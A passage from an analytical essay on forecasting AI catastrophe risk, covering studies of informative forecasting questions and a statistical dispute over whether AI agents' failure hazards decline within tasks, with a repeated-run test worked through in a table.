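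McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, made a more laborious search for informative questions. They interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters, wrote 75 questions and had eight superforecasters rate them. They compared each question with the most informative one possible, which would reveal for certain whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. The best question, whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, reached 6.3 percent of that maximum. The best of the popular questions from forecasting sites reached 0.3 percent. The superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harm, but the answers to those arrive late.

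The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, although they disagree enormously about how likely extinction is. We therefore can't yet use their short-term accuracy to decide which group to believe about the long-term risk.

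### Whether a decline is real

Even if a forecaster's falling hazards pass every test, we may not know why they fall. A recent dispute about AI agents shows what is needed to find out.

The constant chance of failure per minute that Ord suggested for AI agents rests on METR's tests, which measure a task's length by the time a human would need. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the same data:

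chance of success on a task of length t = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale, and k determines whether the hazard falls during a task (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1). Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For humans, k was about 0.37. An agent that has survived the first hour would then be less likely to fail in the second. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted Hamilton's finding and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard, mainly because the result held for every model.

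Hamilton's Weibull curve fits no better than the logistic curve that METR uses. Ord notes that the two curves' predictions differ greatly for high reliability. The tasks that an agent completes 99 percent of the time are one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that METR's curve can't show what happens within a task. The curve compares short tasks with longer ones, and tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for an agent. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of failing in each hour on half of all tasks, and a 1 percent chance on the other half. It then succeeds on 74.5 percent of one-hour tasks and 61.5 percent of two-hour tasks. The apparent hazard drops from 25.5 percent in the first hour to 17.4 percent in the second, although the hazard within each task is constant. The three-hazard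 example works the same way, with possible worlds in place of tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Zhao's remedy is to run the agent on the same task twice. The table (own calculation, in percent) compares this explanation with one in which all tasks are equally hard and the hazard really falls.

| | Tasks differ, constant hazard in each | Tasks alike, falling hazard |
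|---|---|---|
| Success on a one-hour task | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| Success on a two-hour task | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| Two successes in two runs of the same one-hour task | 61.5 | 55.5 |

Repeated runs separate the two columns immediately, which no number of single runs could do. If the hazard within each task is constant, doing a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as doing a two-hour task once. Doing the short task twice is harder if the hazard falls during a task, and easier if it rises.

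METR's public data include repeated runs. Zhao found no clear evidence in them of a falling hazard for any model, but did find evidence of a rising hazard for the five strongest models in the older of two data releases. For these five, succeeding twice at a task was about as hard as succeeding once at a task 1.2 to 1.35 times as long (own conversion). If the hazard were constant, the equivalent task would be twice as long.

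This is good evidence against reading a falling hazard off METR's curve, since anyone can check the argument by hand. The evidence that the hazard rises is much weaker. It depends on runs of the same task being independent and on the mix of hard and easy tasks being the same at every length. In the newer release, the result disappears for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR timed with people. Even if k is above 1, the reason may be that difficulty grows faster with task length for agents than for humans. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, so the data analysis in particular deserves an independent check. To settle the matter, researchers would have to give agents the same task cut off at several lengths.

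### When there is no second run

The world provides only one record of the time before a first AI disaster, just as a single run of a single task provides only one record of an AI agent. If no disaster has happened yet, that record can't be used to tell whether the risk has fallen or was always low.

Economists studying unemployment faced the same problem. People who have been out of work for longer are less likely to find a job soon, either because long unemployment hurts their chances or because the most employable people find work first. Zhao points to two solutions from that literature. Researchers can follow the same people through several spells of unemployment or use observed differences between people.

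Both have rough counterparts for AI. Incidents below the threshold recur, so researchers can compare successive models on the same test, as with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which is like following people through several spells. They can also compare companies that have different controls, or deployments that give agents different access. If failures become rarer from one model to the next on an unchanged test, the chance per run has really fallen in that setting, since the forecaster's learning could not make the failures rarer.

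Forecasters must still use judgement to get from those failures to the chance of a disaster, most of all for events like extinction, where researchers can repeat only some of the stages that would lead to it. But a forecaster who believes that the danger is shrinking can say in advance which failure rate should drop, on which test and by how much. If it doesn't drop and there is still no disaster, she may keep lowering her estimate, but only because the time without a disaster makes it less likely that the chance per period is high.
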